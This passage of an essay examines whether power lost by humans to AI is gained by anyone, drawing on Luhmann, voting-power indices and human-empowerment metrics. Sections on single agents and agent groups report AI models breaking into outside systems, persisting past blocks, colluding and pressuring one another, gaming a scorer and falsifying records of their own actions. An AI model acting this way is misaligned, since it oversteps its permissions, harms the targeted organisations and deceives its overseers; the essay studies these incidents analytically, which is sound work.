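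A brief version of this has already happened in financial markets. During the American stock market's "flash crash" on 6 May 2010, high-frequency traders' programs bought and sold more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds, mostly passing them back and forth among themselves. No person could have followed those trades as they happened. But the market needed human understanding again within hours, when people at the exchanges decided which transactions counted and cancelled many share trades made at absurd prices.

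If the interval grew from hours to years, the second reading of Luhmann would apply. Payments and rulings would still connect with earlier ones, but people would be part of the environment in a much harsher sense than he intended, able to affect the systems only as weather does. Nobody would have taken their veto. Social systems don't possess power in his theory, so they could not have gained what people lost. Power itself would also shrink, as it does on Parsons's definition when compliant machines replace officials, because Luhmann saw no need for power over someone who can't refuse.

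Luhmann warned that modern society depends so heavily on what its specialised systems deliver that restructuring society and losing it would be catastrophic. He was writing about functional differentiation, but a society that relied on AI agents for its food and electricity might face the same difficulty if it tried to stop using them.

Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, who draw on Luhmann, proposed in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that an industry fund should compensate victims when many interconnected algorithms cause damage together and no one can identify who made the decision. The fund would pay for the damage but would not restore anyone's ability to prevent it.

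### Rulers whom the theory misses

Guzzini (2001), a scholar of international relations, gives the most thorough criticism of Luhmann's concept of power in *Another sociology for IR?*. In 1975 Luhmann thought that power could arise wherever people communicate. Later he tied it ever more closely to politics, while also giving politics the same rank as the other social systems. Guzzini argues that either change alone would have left power important, but that together they leave very little of it.

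This matters, in Guzzini's view, because calling something an exercise of power implies that somebody could have acted differently and owes an explanation. If a mining company poisons a river, people who describe this as power can demand that the company justify itself, while those who describe it as the economy following its code have nobody to ask. Guzzini therefore sees a technocratic and conservative bias in Luhmann's late theory, and compares it to Margaret Thatcher's slogan that there is no alternative.

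He prefers the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who also divided society into separate fields but thought that people carry resources from one to another. Money doesn't make someone a respected artist, for example, but it can help pay for a gallery. On Bourdieu's view, the owner of a leading AI company might use wealth to get political access, use that access to get favourable laws, and so gain an advantage in several fields at once. The same people can therefore be near the top of most parts of a society, even if it has no single centre.

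Guzzini also doubts Luhmann's view that violence is always the threat behind power. Nuclear warheads, for example, are of little use for influencing another country's interest rates. He adds that Soviet leaders during the Cold War preferred to keep relations with the West on military terms because they expected to do worse on economic ones.

In *Die Politik der Gesellschaft*, Luhmann did not dispute that power helps to create social inequality, but he declined to call this politics. He warned that people who did so might wrongly believe they could change such things by reforming the state. This warning is too strong. The richest 1% of people in Britain owned roughly two thirds of its private wealth before the First World War and about a fifth by the 1980s. Wars and rising home ownership explain some of the fall, but so do heavy taxes on large estates.

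German critics made the same point for decades. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who still saw classes and humankind as the makers of history, regarded the theory as conservative ideology, but that doesn't show that it is false. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf had a better argument when he and Luhmann debated in 1988 whether politicians can steer society. Scharpf had compared how Austria, Britain, Sweden and West Germany dealt with the economic crisis of the 1970s. Unemployment stayed much lower in Austria and Sweden, partly because of what governments and unions there chose to do together. Even this modest ability to steer society is something people can lose.

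Read thinks Luhmann improved on Parsons in some respects but, like him, doesn't tell us what individuals, classes or parties gain or lose. This criticism is slightly unfair, since Luhmann did say that superiors and subordinates can both become more powerful, but it is right about society at large. Luhmann gives us no method for finding out, for example, whether AI has made nurses less powerful and investors more so.

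### What would count against Luhmann

A few governments do look like centres. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the sale of shares in Ant Group, a huge payments company, two days before trading was due to start and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. In 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry. A follower of Luhmann could reply that parents went on hiring tutors in secret, so the government could forbid the trade but not control what families wanted.

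In 1948, with Stalin's support, the Soviet biologist Trofim Lysenko had his mistaken theory of heredity declared official doctrine, and geneticists lost their posts. The party could decide who taught biology, but its doctrine didn't change how wheat grew, and genetics returned in the 1960s. This fits Luhmann's view that a political command can't make a claim true.

Luhmann's claim that modern society has no centre may be impossible to refute, if every powerful centre counts as a relapse into an older kind of society or as bound to fail. A fair test would be whether a single group could settle prices, verdicts and scientific disputes for decades without the shortages and false results that the Soviet Union suffered. AI makes this less far-fetched, because past planners failed partly for lack of information. If a government with advanced AI succeeded, the lack of a centre would turn out to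 reflect the limits of human administrators rather than the nature of modern society.

Luhmann's assumption that communication needs human minds is easier to test. It would be wrong if AI agents ran a market for years without anyone needing to understand or correct it. It would hold if people had to keep stepping in to decide what the transactions meant, as they did after the flash crash.

Luhmann doubted that anyone could measure power directly, which might otherwise settle some of these disputes. According to Guzzini, he thought that people rely on rank, reputation and past victories because they can't compare power itself. A true measure would destroy these substitutes and so change who gave way to whom. If two rival states learned which of them would win a war, they would have no reason to fight it, and the weaker would have to concede at once. Luhmann expected scientists to produce only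 another substitute, which politicians would readily ignore.

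## What formal measures of power show about its total

Luhmann doubted that anyone could measure power directly, and Baldwin argued that politics has no common unit. Voting under a fixed rule is the main exception. If a rule states which combinations of votes pass a proposal, anyone can calculate how much each vote matters and check whether the amounts add up to the same total under every rule. The result depends on whether the measure treats power as a share of a prize or as influence over what happens.

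### Shares of a prize and influence over an outcome

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed the best-known measure in 1954. In their model, committee members join the yes side one at a time, and the member whose arrival gives that side enough votes to win is the pivot. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders of joining in which that member is the pivot. Every order has exactly one pivot, so the shares always add up to 1.

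The British geneticist Lionel Penrose had published a different measure in 1946, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented in the 1960s. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the chance that a member's vote decides the outcome when everyone else votes by tossing a coin. The members' chances need not add up to any particular number, because in a given vote several members might each have been able to change the result, or none might.

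Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, argue that researchers confused two ideas for decades. P-power is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide, and I-power is a voter's potential influence over whether a proposal passes. P-power suits parties dividing up ministries after an election, but it fits a vote on a flood wall poorly because the wall protects the whole valley, including those who voted against it. Shapley wrote that in his voting games gaining power is itself the payoff, which fixes the total in advance, much as counting wins did for Dahl and Polsby.

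Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, approved of this consequence. If one member's Shapley–Shubik index falls to zero, the others' must rise, so power never disappears from the system. Under Dahl's definition, everyone's power could be zero at once. Riker's example has three people who have equal chances to influence an outcome but cannot influence one another. The Shapley–Shubik index would give each of them a third of the power, and Dahl's definition would give them none. Riker reasoned that as long as there are outcomes, someone must be able to influence them. But Giddens's segregated chessboard is an outcome that nobody could choose, and when a committee can't agree, the outcome is that nothing happens.

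In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, the sociologist Coleman (1968) measured the power of a group as well as that of its members. He thought that committees seldom divide spoils and mostly decide whether to do something. He defined the power of a collectivity to act as the share of all possible combinations of votes that pass a proposal.

He found that the rules of the United Nations Security Council had left it almost unable to act from the start. Each of the five permanent members could block a resolution, and at least two of the other six members also had to agree. Only 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes (2.8%) meet both conditions. After the council grew from 11 members to 15 in the mid-1960s, the figure fell to 2.6%, so more states had a vote but the council as a whole was slightly less able to act. These figures count a permanent member's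 abstention as a veto, but Felsenthal and Machover point out that an abstention does not block a resolution.

### Three people and a machine

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo run a charitable fund and vote on each grant by majority. Ana's vote decides the outcome when Ben and Cleo disagree, which happens half the time if they vote at random. Ben and Cleo each have the same chance of deciding it, so the three chances add up to 1.5. This sum is the average number of people who could have changed the result on their own. Two people could have done so in each of the six combinations of votes that split two to one, and nobody could in the two where all three agree.

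They then require all three votes for every grant. Ana's vote now decides the outcome only when Ben and Cleo both vote yes, which has a 1/4 chance. The total falls to 0.75. Everyone has lost half their influence, and the example has nobody else who could have gained it.

The Shapley–Shubik index doesn't reflect the change. Under majority rule the pivot is the second person to join, and under the new rule it is the third. Each person is second in a third of the orders and third in a third of them, so each person's index is still 1/3.

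Suppose that instead of requiring unanimity, the three had bought an AI system whose recommendation stands unless all of them reject it. The machine counts as a fourth voter that is equally likely to recommend yes or no. Ana's vote decides the outcome only when Ben and Cleo both oppose the machine, so her chance of deciding it is again 1/4. The machine's recommendation decides the outcome unless all three people agree, which happens in two of their eight combinations of votes, so its chance is 3/4. The total is 1.5, as it was under majority rule. The Shapley–Shubik index now gives each person 1/6 and the machine 1/2, because the machine is the pivot whenever it joins second or third out of four.

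The table adds a last case, in which Ana takes over and decides alone.

| | Majority | Unanimity | Machine's advice stands | Ana alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of deciding | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Ana 1, others 0 |
| Machine's chance of deciding | – | – | 3/4 | – |
| Sum of these chances | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Each person's Shapley–Shubik index | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | Ana 1, others 0 |
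| Machine's Shapley–Shubik index | – | – | 1/2 | – |
| Chance that a grant passes | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

By the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, Ana, Ben and Cleo lose the same amount of power under unanimity as they do to the machine. Each of them gets the result they voted for in 3/4 of cases under majority rule, and in 5/8 under either of the other rules. Someone whose vote never mattered would still get the result they voted for half the time, by luck. The only difference between the two losses is that the machine gains power in one, while no one gains any under unanimity. When Ana takes over, she gains 1/2 while Ben and Cleo together lose 1.

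The total of 1.5 under both majority rule and the machine is a coincidence. When five people decide by majority, each has a 3/8 chance of casting the deciding vote, for a total of 1.875.

Unanimity did give each person a veto, which is a gain in one kind of power. Coleman called this the power to prevent action and measured it as the chance that a voter could have blocked a proposal that passed. He measured the power to initiate action separately, as the chance that a voter could have rescued a proposal that failed. Under majority rule both are 1/2 for each person. Under unanimity the power to prevent rises to 1 and the power to initiate falls to 1/7. If Cleo dislikes most grants, she may well prefer the new rule. Everyone still lost influence overall, because a veto matters only when a grant would otherwise pass, and seven in eight now fail.

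People often accept such losses in return for benefits. Coleman later described how people who join or invest in corporate bodies give up direct control and receive benefits "at the price of loss of power". He presented methods for calculating how much power a society's members had lost in this way. Ana, Ben and Cleo might similarly think the machine chose better grants than they did, and be glad they bought it.

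### From votes to power in general

The unanimity case proves that the idea of losing power without anyone gaining it is coherent. On a precise and widely used measure of influence, three people lose power and no person or machine gains any. Anyone who claims that every loss must have a matching gain therefore needs a reason to reject this measure.

A voting rule comes with a complete list of possible outcomes, and an economy or a culture doesn't, so results about voting do not prove that power outside committees behaves the same way. The measure also assumes that people vote at random. If Ben always copied Ana, Cleo's vote would never decide anything under majority rule, but her measured power would still be 1/2. In *On the Objective Study of Crowd Behaviour* (1952), Penrose replied that an elected representative's future decisions are hard to predict, so votes are more random than they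 seem to those who cast them. In *A Priori Voting Power* (2003), Felsenthal and Machover discuss the objection that such figures are worthless because they ignore how people actually vote. The best defence is that the figures describe the rule and not the people who use it, which makes them much more useful for drafting a constitution than for working out who runs a country.

The example also counts the power of individuals. If Ana, Ben and Cleo all want the same thing, they get it under every rule, though under Ana's sole rule they get it because she agrees. As a united group, they have lost no power to the machine. Similarly, humanity could overrule almost any system if everyone agreed to do so, but people seldom all agree.

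Felsenthal and Machover argue that researchers wrongly treated influence as something that can be added up and transferred, like money. In one of their examples, three members must all agree and a fourth has no vote. If the rule changes so that any three of the four are enough, each original member's chance of casting the deciding vote rises from 1/4 to 3/8. The fourth member's chance rises from zero to 3/8, so everyone gains. But each original member's share of the total falls from 1/3 to 1/4, so researchers who looked only at shares would conclude that the three had given power away. Felsenthal and Machover admit that they made this kind of mistake in 1995 and took three years to correct it.

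In the unanimity case, each of the three people has less influence than before. This can be checked one person at a time, without adding anything up.

### Abilities and opposed goals

Peter Morriss, a philosopher who treats all power as power-to, was one of the few people who knew Penrose's work when it was almost forgotten. He championed it in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987) and rejected the Shapley–Shubik index. He also held that power, understood as ability, is never constant-sum. A person's ability is not a share of a common stock, so one person can learn to swim without anyone else losing that ability. Two people can even both be able to take the last seat on a bus, though only one of them will.

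This is a strong reply to the claim that gains and losses must always match, though they sometimes do. If Ben replaces Ana as sole decider, he gains exactly the ability she loses. Some abilities also depend on other people lacking them, and we can't tell from Morriss's argument how common those are.

Stavrianos measured a player's power as the best result they could get against the others' actual moves, and showed that competition can limit people's combined power. In matching pennies, suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, and Bob wins when the two players say different words. If Alice always says "heads" and Bob always says "tails", Bob wins every time. Alice could also win every time by switching to "tails", so each has a power of 1 and the total is 2. If both learn to choose at random, neither can do better than win half the time, and the total falls to 1. Both have lost power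 because each stopped making a mistake that the other could exploit.

Stavrianos and his mentor, the AI researcher Alex Turner, first posted the proof on the forum LessWrong as midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. In the comments, Turner wrote that he had expected the total to be constant and was surprised to be wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo was troubled that total power came out higher the worse everybody played. He suggested measuring "useful power", defined as each player's share of the total. Turner replied that this would make a varying quantity look constant. Felsenthal and Machover make the same complaint about voting shares.

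Kokotajlo had a point, though, since chess beginners are not powerful in any ordinary sense. The measure describes opportunities that players have but don't notice. It is therefore a poor guide to who controls events, but a reasonable guide to how much better anyone could do.

The proof covers only players whose goals are completely opposed. Once none of them makes mistakes that the others can exploit, one player can gain only as much power as the others lose. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that players with identical goals can all have the most power possible at the same time. A follow-up essay, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, proposes that the scarcity of power depends on how closely the players' goals agree. This general relationship is still a conjecture, but if it is right, very capable AI systems would make power close to constant-sum in a conflict with humans,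 but not in a partnership with them.

### Measuring the power that people keep

Some researchers want to measure human power so that AI systems can protect it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, roughly count how many goals a person could achieve. For each goal the person might have, the AI system estimates the chance that they would achieve it if they tried, without guessing which goal they actually have. It squares these chances and adds them up, which favours reliable results. Someone who is sure to get whichever of two things they choose scores 2, while someone who gets one or the other by the toss of a coin scores 0.5. The base-2 logarithm of the score gives power in bits, so a free choice between two goals is one bit.

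For Ana's fund, the measure counts two possible goals, that a grant passes and that it fails. The calculation assumes that the other voters choose at random and leaves out any discount for delay. Under majority rule, Ana has a 3/4 chance of getting either result, so she scores 9/16 + 9/16, or about 1.13. Under unanimity, she can always stop a grant but can get one passed only a quarter of the time, so she scores 1 + 1/16, or about 1.06. With the machine, she has a 5/8 chance of getting either result and scores about 0.78.

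On this measure, too, everyone loses power under unanimity and no one gains it. But the loss is much smaller than the loss to the machine, whereas the Penrose–Banzhaf measure makes the two equal. The difference arises because the veto lets Ana be certain of one result. *Various Concepts of Power Equivalence Among Ostensibly Unrelated Approaches* (1976) notes that different approaches to power lead to different amounts. Here both measures show the same people losing power but give different sizes for the loss, which is a problem for anyone who wants to calculate a total.

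Heitzig and Potham combine different people's power by adding up each person's lack of power, rather than the power itself. In the simplest version, a person's lack is 1 divided by their score. Suppose two people each have a free choice between two goals. Each has a lack of 1/2, for a total of 1. If one of them loses that choice, that person's lack rises to 1, so the total is above 1 even if the other person gains a million new options. Measured in bits, their combined power would rise from 2 to about 20 in that case. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula to stop an AI system from taking away one person's last choice to empower somebody else.

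In a test of the measure, a locked door separated a person from part of a small simulated world. The AI system received no reward for helping the person reach any particular place. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar formula from a list of requirements. One is that taking power from a stronger person and giving it to a weaker one should raise the total, as long as the stronger person stays at least as strong as the weaker. If a single person faces two unrelated choices, the power from each can be added. They note that their other requirements rule out requiring this for several people. Their total therefore measures power and also expresses a judgement about how it should be spread. The formula makes that judgement explicit, whereas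 the 0-to-1 score for human agency leaves it to the assessor.

This total excludes the AI system's own power. Heitzig and Potham expect that a system following their formula might gain more power than the people it helps. For example, it might do research and share all its findings, some of which only the system could understand well enough to use. Human power and the system's power would then both grow, but the system's would grow more.

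Human power and AI power would be difficult to put on one scale. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies a person who relies on an AI adviser, and defines power differently for each. The person's power is what they can still secure for themselves. The adviser's power is how far it can move the world away from the course the person would otherwise have taken, including by doing damage. If an adviser persuades someone to sell a house for far less than it is worth, the person's loss and the adviser's influence are both real, but subtracting one from the other makes no sense. The equation *T* = *H* + *N*, which adds human and non-human power into a total, assumes that both come in the same units, but sensible measures of each may not.

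A measure of power can also go up while people lose the ability to get what they want. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) compare two control panels that an AI system might set up for someone with four possible goals and three moves. One panel has seven switches that do nothing useful. The person can flip one switch or none at each move, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of influence. The other panel has a working button for each goal. The person can achieve one of the four goals at any of the three moves, or none, which makes only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A system told to maximise influence, measured by how many different histories the person's actions could produce, would offer the useless switches.

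Being able to work out someone's goal from what happens doesn't show that the person can achieve it. If every button reliably produced another button's result, an observer could still tell what the person was after, but the person would never get it. In 50,000 randomly generated situations without such traps, the measures tended to rise and fall together, but they often differed on which situation was best.

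There is still little evidence about real users. Privacy rules limited *Who's in Charge?* to single conversations. It looked for outcomes, such as a person adopting values that are not their own. It does not treat these outcomes as a measure of capacity, since someone can leave a chat with a false belief and be as capable as before.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that an operator could run on a deployed system's logs. It compares how often people achieve their goals with how often they would by chance. It needs reliable records of those goals, and someone has to decide in advance which ones to count. A gap that shrank over several years would suggest that users were losing power. But the theory behind the check covers only one person and one AI system, so the logs could not show whether other people, or the system itself, had gained what the users lost.

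## Whether AI-run systems can hold the power that humans lose

In the example of Ana's charitable fund, the machine had a 3/4 chance of deciding each grant because the rules gave it a vote. That figure describes the machine's effect on grants, but it doesn't show whether the machine has power or is only the means by which Ana, Ben and Cleo lost theirs. One of the three claims that cannot all be true is that only people and human groups hold power. Anyone who believes it would count the machine's power as zero and conclude that nobody gained what Ana, Ben and Cleo lost. Whether that is right depends on what it takes to hold power.

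### What a power-holder must be able to do

In ordinary English, almost anything can have power. Read notes that the Oxford English Dictionary's definitions of "power" include a thing's capacity to produce some effect. Theorists of social power have mostly wanted a narrower definition.

Many accounts of power start from Max Weber's definition in *Economy and Society*. Weber defines power as the chance that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will even against resistance, whatever that chance rests on. It could rest on money, charm, weapons or legal help. But the holder must have a will, and the relationship must be social, which for Weber meant that each side takes account of what the other does. A landslide that blocks a road stops drivers, but it has no power in Weber's sense because it has no will and takes no account of them.

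Read's standard, that a holder of power must desire, deliberate and choose, is stricter than Weber's because it adds deliberation. A guard dog that keeps a burglar out of a yard arguably carries out its will against resistance, as Weber requires, but it probably doesn't weigh alternatives first.

Giddens required less, only the ability to act otherwise and so make a difference. In an earlier book (1979), he also defined power more narrowly, as the capability to secure outcomes that depend on what other agents do.

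Parsons instead requires that a holder of power be able to call on binding obligations and make commitments of its own. Whether it can depends much more on how others treat it than on what goes on inside it.

### A single AI agent

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. In each case a model was working alone on a security exercise. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercise and left the connection open.

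The owners of these systems had defences, and the models got past them, so there was resistance in Weber's sense. It is less clear whose will prevailed. One could say it was the will of the people who set the exercise, as a soldier who takes a bridge carries out the general's will. But nobody at Anthropic wanted the models to attack these organisations, so if anyone's will selected those targets, it was the model's. Unwanted damage alone doesn't show a will, since a runaway lorry can cause it. But when Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, found one route blocked, it looked for another, and it did this several times. People mostly rely on this kind of persistence when they attribute a will to someone they have never spoken to.

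The models also write out their reasoning before they act, which looks like deliberation. Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased towards carrying on with the task. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system. This shows that the model deliberated badly, as people also do when they want to finish a job. A more serious doubt is whether the written reasoning determined the model's actions, because Anthropic found weak signs that the model's statements sometimes differed from its internal state.

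Desire is the most disputed requirement. *AI Wellbeing*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, argues that on many leading theories of the mind, some existing AI systems already have beliefs and desires, because they store goals, make plans and act on them. Carissa Véliz's *Moral Zombies* (2021) argues that algorithms are not moral agents because they feel nothing, and only a being that can feel pain understands what it means to inflict it. But a being might have power without being a moral agent. If Véliz is right and AI systems do hold power, nobody could sensibly blame them for how they use it.

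Giddens requires that an agent could have acted otherwise. Anthropic could test this in a model, as nobody can in a person, by rerunning it from an earlier moment. One internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but in most of the reruns it carried on. So it could have acted otherwise, but chance can also produce different outcomes. Claude Opus 4.7 provides better evidence because it responded to reasons, going ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 responded less. Making it clearer that the setting was real hardly changed what it did, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon its task and couldn't, whereas an employee in that position could have left.

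Anthropic also rebuilt the situation as a simulation. In one test based on it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. If developers can change how often a model chooses to do harm, one could say that the power belongs to them and not to the model. Lukes wrote that getting others to have the desires you want them to have may be the supreme exercise of power. But Anthropic had not wanted this behaviour, did not foresee it from its tests before release, and found no single cause. A developer that can't foresee how its model will behave has only limited power over that behaviour.

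Today's agents fail Parsons's requirement most clearly. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate him. The chatbot's words committed the airline, but Moffatt couldn't hold the chatbot to anything. In Parsons's terms, the chatbot could pass on the power of an office, as a junior clerk does, but it had no power of its own.

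Yet people could change this requirement more easily than the others. Read argues that what power is depends partly on what people collectively think it is. If a country's citizens accepted an AI judge's rulings as binding and expected the police to enforce them, the judge would have power in Parsons's sense even if it had no desires.

### Hundreds of agents acting together

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Despite this, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and that about 700 had joined the break-in. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI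 systems, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

Together, the agents achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even over a long run. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others divided theirs up and passed on the parts. They developed terms for claiming work, vetoing a step and calling a halt, although their cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict. To get results that would help the others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. In many cases other agents had sought them out and talked them into it, sometimes with considerable pressure.

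If people had done this, Arendt would have called it acting in concert, which she considered the source of all power. An agent that talked another into ruining its own task would also have power over it by Dahl's definition, with no human on either side of the relationship. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, but more than 90% of those active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. According to Wijk and colleagues, they did so even though they recognised that the activity was out of bounds and unethical.

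An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which could explain why they accepted assignments so readily. But armies also train recruits to follow orders, and armies still have power. A stronger reason to doubt that the group had power is that it could not keep itself in existence. Arendt thought that a group loses its power when its members disperse, and these members had no say in whether to disperse. They stopped when their runs ended, which depended on limits that OpenAI had set. By the morning of 12 July many runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified, and activity around Hugging Face dropped sharply. The attack had also failed to produce what the agents were looking for.

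A separate question is whether the 1,200 agents had a will as a group. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is an agent in its own right if it can form judgements and goals that are consistent enough to act on. A company with a board usually qualifies, but a crowd running for the same train doesn't. The OpenAI agents were somewhere in between. They divided the work and shared the goal of getting a passing score on tasks that many of them had found to be impossible, but they had no settled way of deciding what the group would do.

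In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List extends the comparison, describing companies and AI systems as non-human agents that pursue goals and can affect the social world. People readily accept that a company has power even though it feels nothing, so they need a reason other than lack of feeling to deny that AI systems have power. The usual reason is that people direct companies. People direct most AI systems too, but not agents doing something that the people in charge neither chose nor knew about.

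The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the tests were scored, because they had wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would examine how they had reached their answers. Hobbes's definition of power still applies, since he described power as the means to obtain an "apparent" good, and a mistaken goal still seems good to whoever pursues it.

Apparently nobody came out of the incident with more power. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Until the shutdown, Hugging Face had lost sole control of some of its servers. If the agents could hold power, they briefly gained what Hugging Face lost; otherwise, Hugging Face lost some power for a few days and nobody gained it. OpenAI didn't gain it, since it had not picked the target and could not use the access.

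The incident also shows a less obvious loss, in how well people understood what had happened. The investigators had too many records to read themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Its agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators took some time to notice. The investigators also could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. They checked samples by hand and thought the work would have been impossible in the time without AI. Still, they were less sure of what had happened than they would have been after a simpler incident, and no one else had gained the understanding they lacked.

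### Institutions and markets that no agent directs

Suppose 40 banks use AI systems to decide on loans, and each system counts a refusal by another bank against the applicant. A plumber misses one payment while she is in hospital. One bank refuses her a loan, and within a week all 40 have, though nobody decided to shut her out. Her own bank could make an exception, but if it made many, it would attract the customers whom the other banks had good reason to refuse.

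The plumber has lost the ability to borrow, but the market meets none of the requirements for holding power. It has no will, it doesn't deliberate, and at no point could it have refrained. It also makes no commitments, though the individual banks do. This is close to Giddens's chessboard and to the view that nobody possesses power, which Luhmann applied to governments as well as markets.

Unlike a market, an institution may have a procedure for adopting and changing goals. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may come to effectively own themselves. Such a system might pay for its computing power from its earnings, hire other systems and decide what to do with the surplus. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing US company law could let an AI system control a company with no human members, although other lawyers dispute this. Such a company could sign contracts,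 sue and be sued. It would meet Parsons's requirement to the extent that people accepted its commitments, and Giddens's as easily as a single agent does.

So "AI-run systems" covers very different things, even if Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI labour will be too fast and complex for people to oversee. A firm whose software can revise its own strategy is a much better candidate for holding power than a market whose prices nobody sets. If humanity lost most of its influence to markets like the one in the banking example, the power people lost would have no obvious new holder, however capable each machine was.

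### Whether effects are enough

The best argument for ignoring the will is that people subject to power may not notice whether there is a will behind it. Suppose a governor who rules an island by decree installs a machine that issues the same kinds of decrees, and then dies. The police enforce the machine's decrees, and the islanders pay the same taxes. If machines can't hold power, the islanders stopped being under anyone's power when the governor died, although nothing in their lives had changed.

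The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as though it had them. Investigators explained the July break-in by asking what the agents were trying to achieve and what they took to be true, and this made sense of thousands of otherwise baffling messages. On Dennett's view, there is hardly any stronger evidence for a will than this, even in people.

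Having large effects is not enough to have power. A hurricane can get a million people to leave a coast where they would otherwise have stayed, which meets Dahl's definition of power if a hurricane can stand in for A. Yet no one thinks that hurricanes rule the coast. People can't threaten a storm, bargain with it or persuade it to wait, so they build walls and improve their forecasts instead. If large effects were enough, a drought would gain power when farmers lose their livelihoods. The total amount of power might then stay constant, but only because every loss would automatically count as a gain for something else.

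One possible test of whether a system can hold power is whether it adjusts what it does to how it expects others to respond. A governor does this when he lowers a tax because he expects a riot. A thermostat responds to the temperature of a room, but it doesn't anticipate that somebody might open a window to trick it. A machine that anticipated responses as the governor does would be hard to distinguish from him, while one that issued decrees from a fixed table would be more like bad weather, even if it had police to enforce them. Weber's requirement that power exist within a social relationship also supports this test.

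The OpenAI agents pass this test to a surprising degree. Among the agents whose records the investigators examined, about 7% successfully falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. They were trying out methods that they hoped would fool the automated scorer, whereas a storm does not try to avoid being forecast. The banking market would mostly fail the test, because it transmits everyone's reactions without anticipating any of them.

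This test will not satisfy Read, because anticipation isn't desire. It treats holding power as a matter of degree, which suits AI systems better than a yes or no. While they run, today's agents seem to hold some power over one another and over the systems they get into, but they depend on people for their tasks, computing resources and continued operation.

### Who answers for what the agents did

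In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without enough safeguards and monitoring to protect the public (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta called the break-in one of 80 known incidents and said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026).

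Bonta was looking for a human party, as Mills would have done, and he had good reason to, because OpenAI chose the tests and could have monitored them better. But a finding against OpenAI would show only that it had the power to prevent the attack and failed to use it, not that it gained the power Hugging Face lost. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes the case as one about public nuisance, a branch of law under which a factory owner may have to answer for a polluted river whether or not anyone profited from the pollution. A court can therefore hold someone responsible for a loss even when no one gained from it.

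Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*, quotes him as saying that the future of AI "depends on the choices we make". Bonta assumed that a responsible company exists and that a court can find it, but the Pope feared that lawmakers could make such a party harder to find.

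Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that companies could use artificial legal persons as shields, leaving victims to sue an entity that had no assets and that punishment would not deter. If Air Canada's argument about its chatbot had succeeded, it would have been a small example of this.

None of this shows that AI systems cannot hold power. People assign responsibility, partly to influence future behaviour, and they may be wise to assign it only to humans. But a country could hold a minister responsible for every decision of an automated ministry even if the minister could not change any of them. If citizens inferred from the minister's responsibility that a human still had the power, they would be wrong, and the Pope's rule would have hidden the loss of human power instead of preventing it.

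### What follows if AI systems cannot hold power

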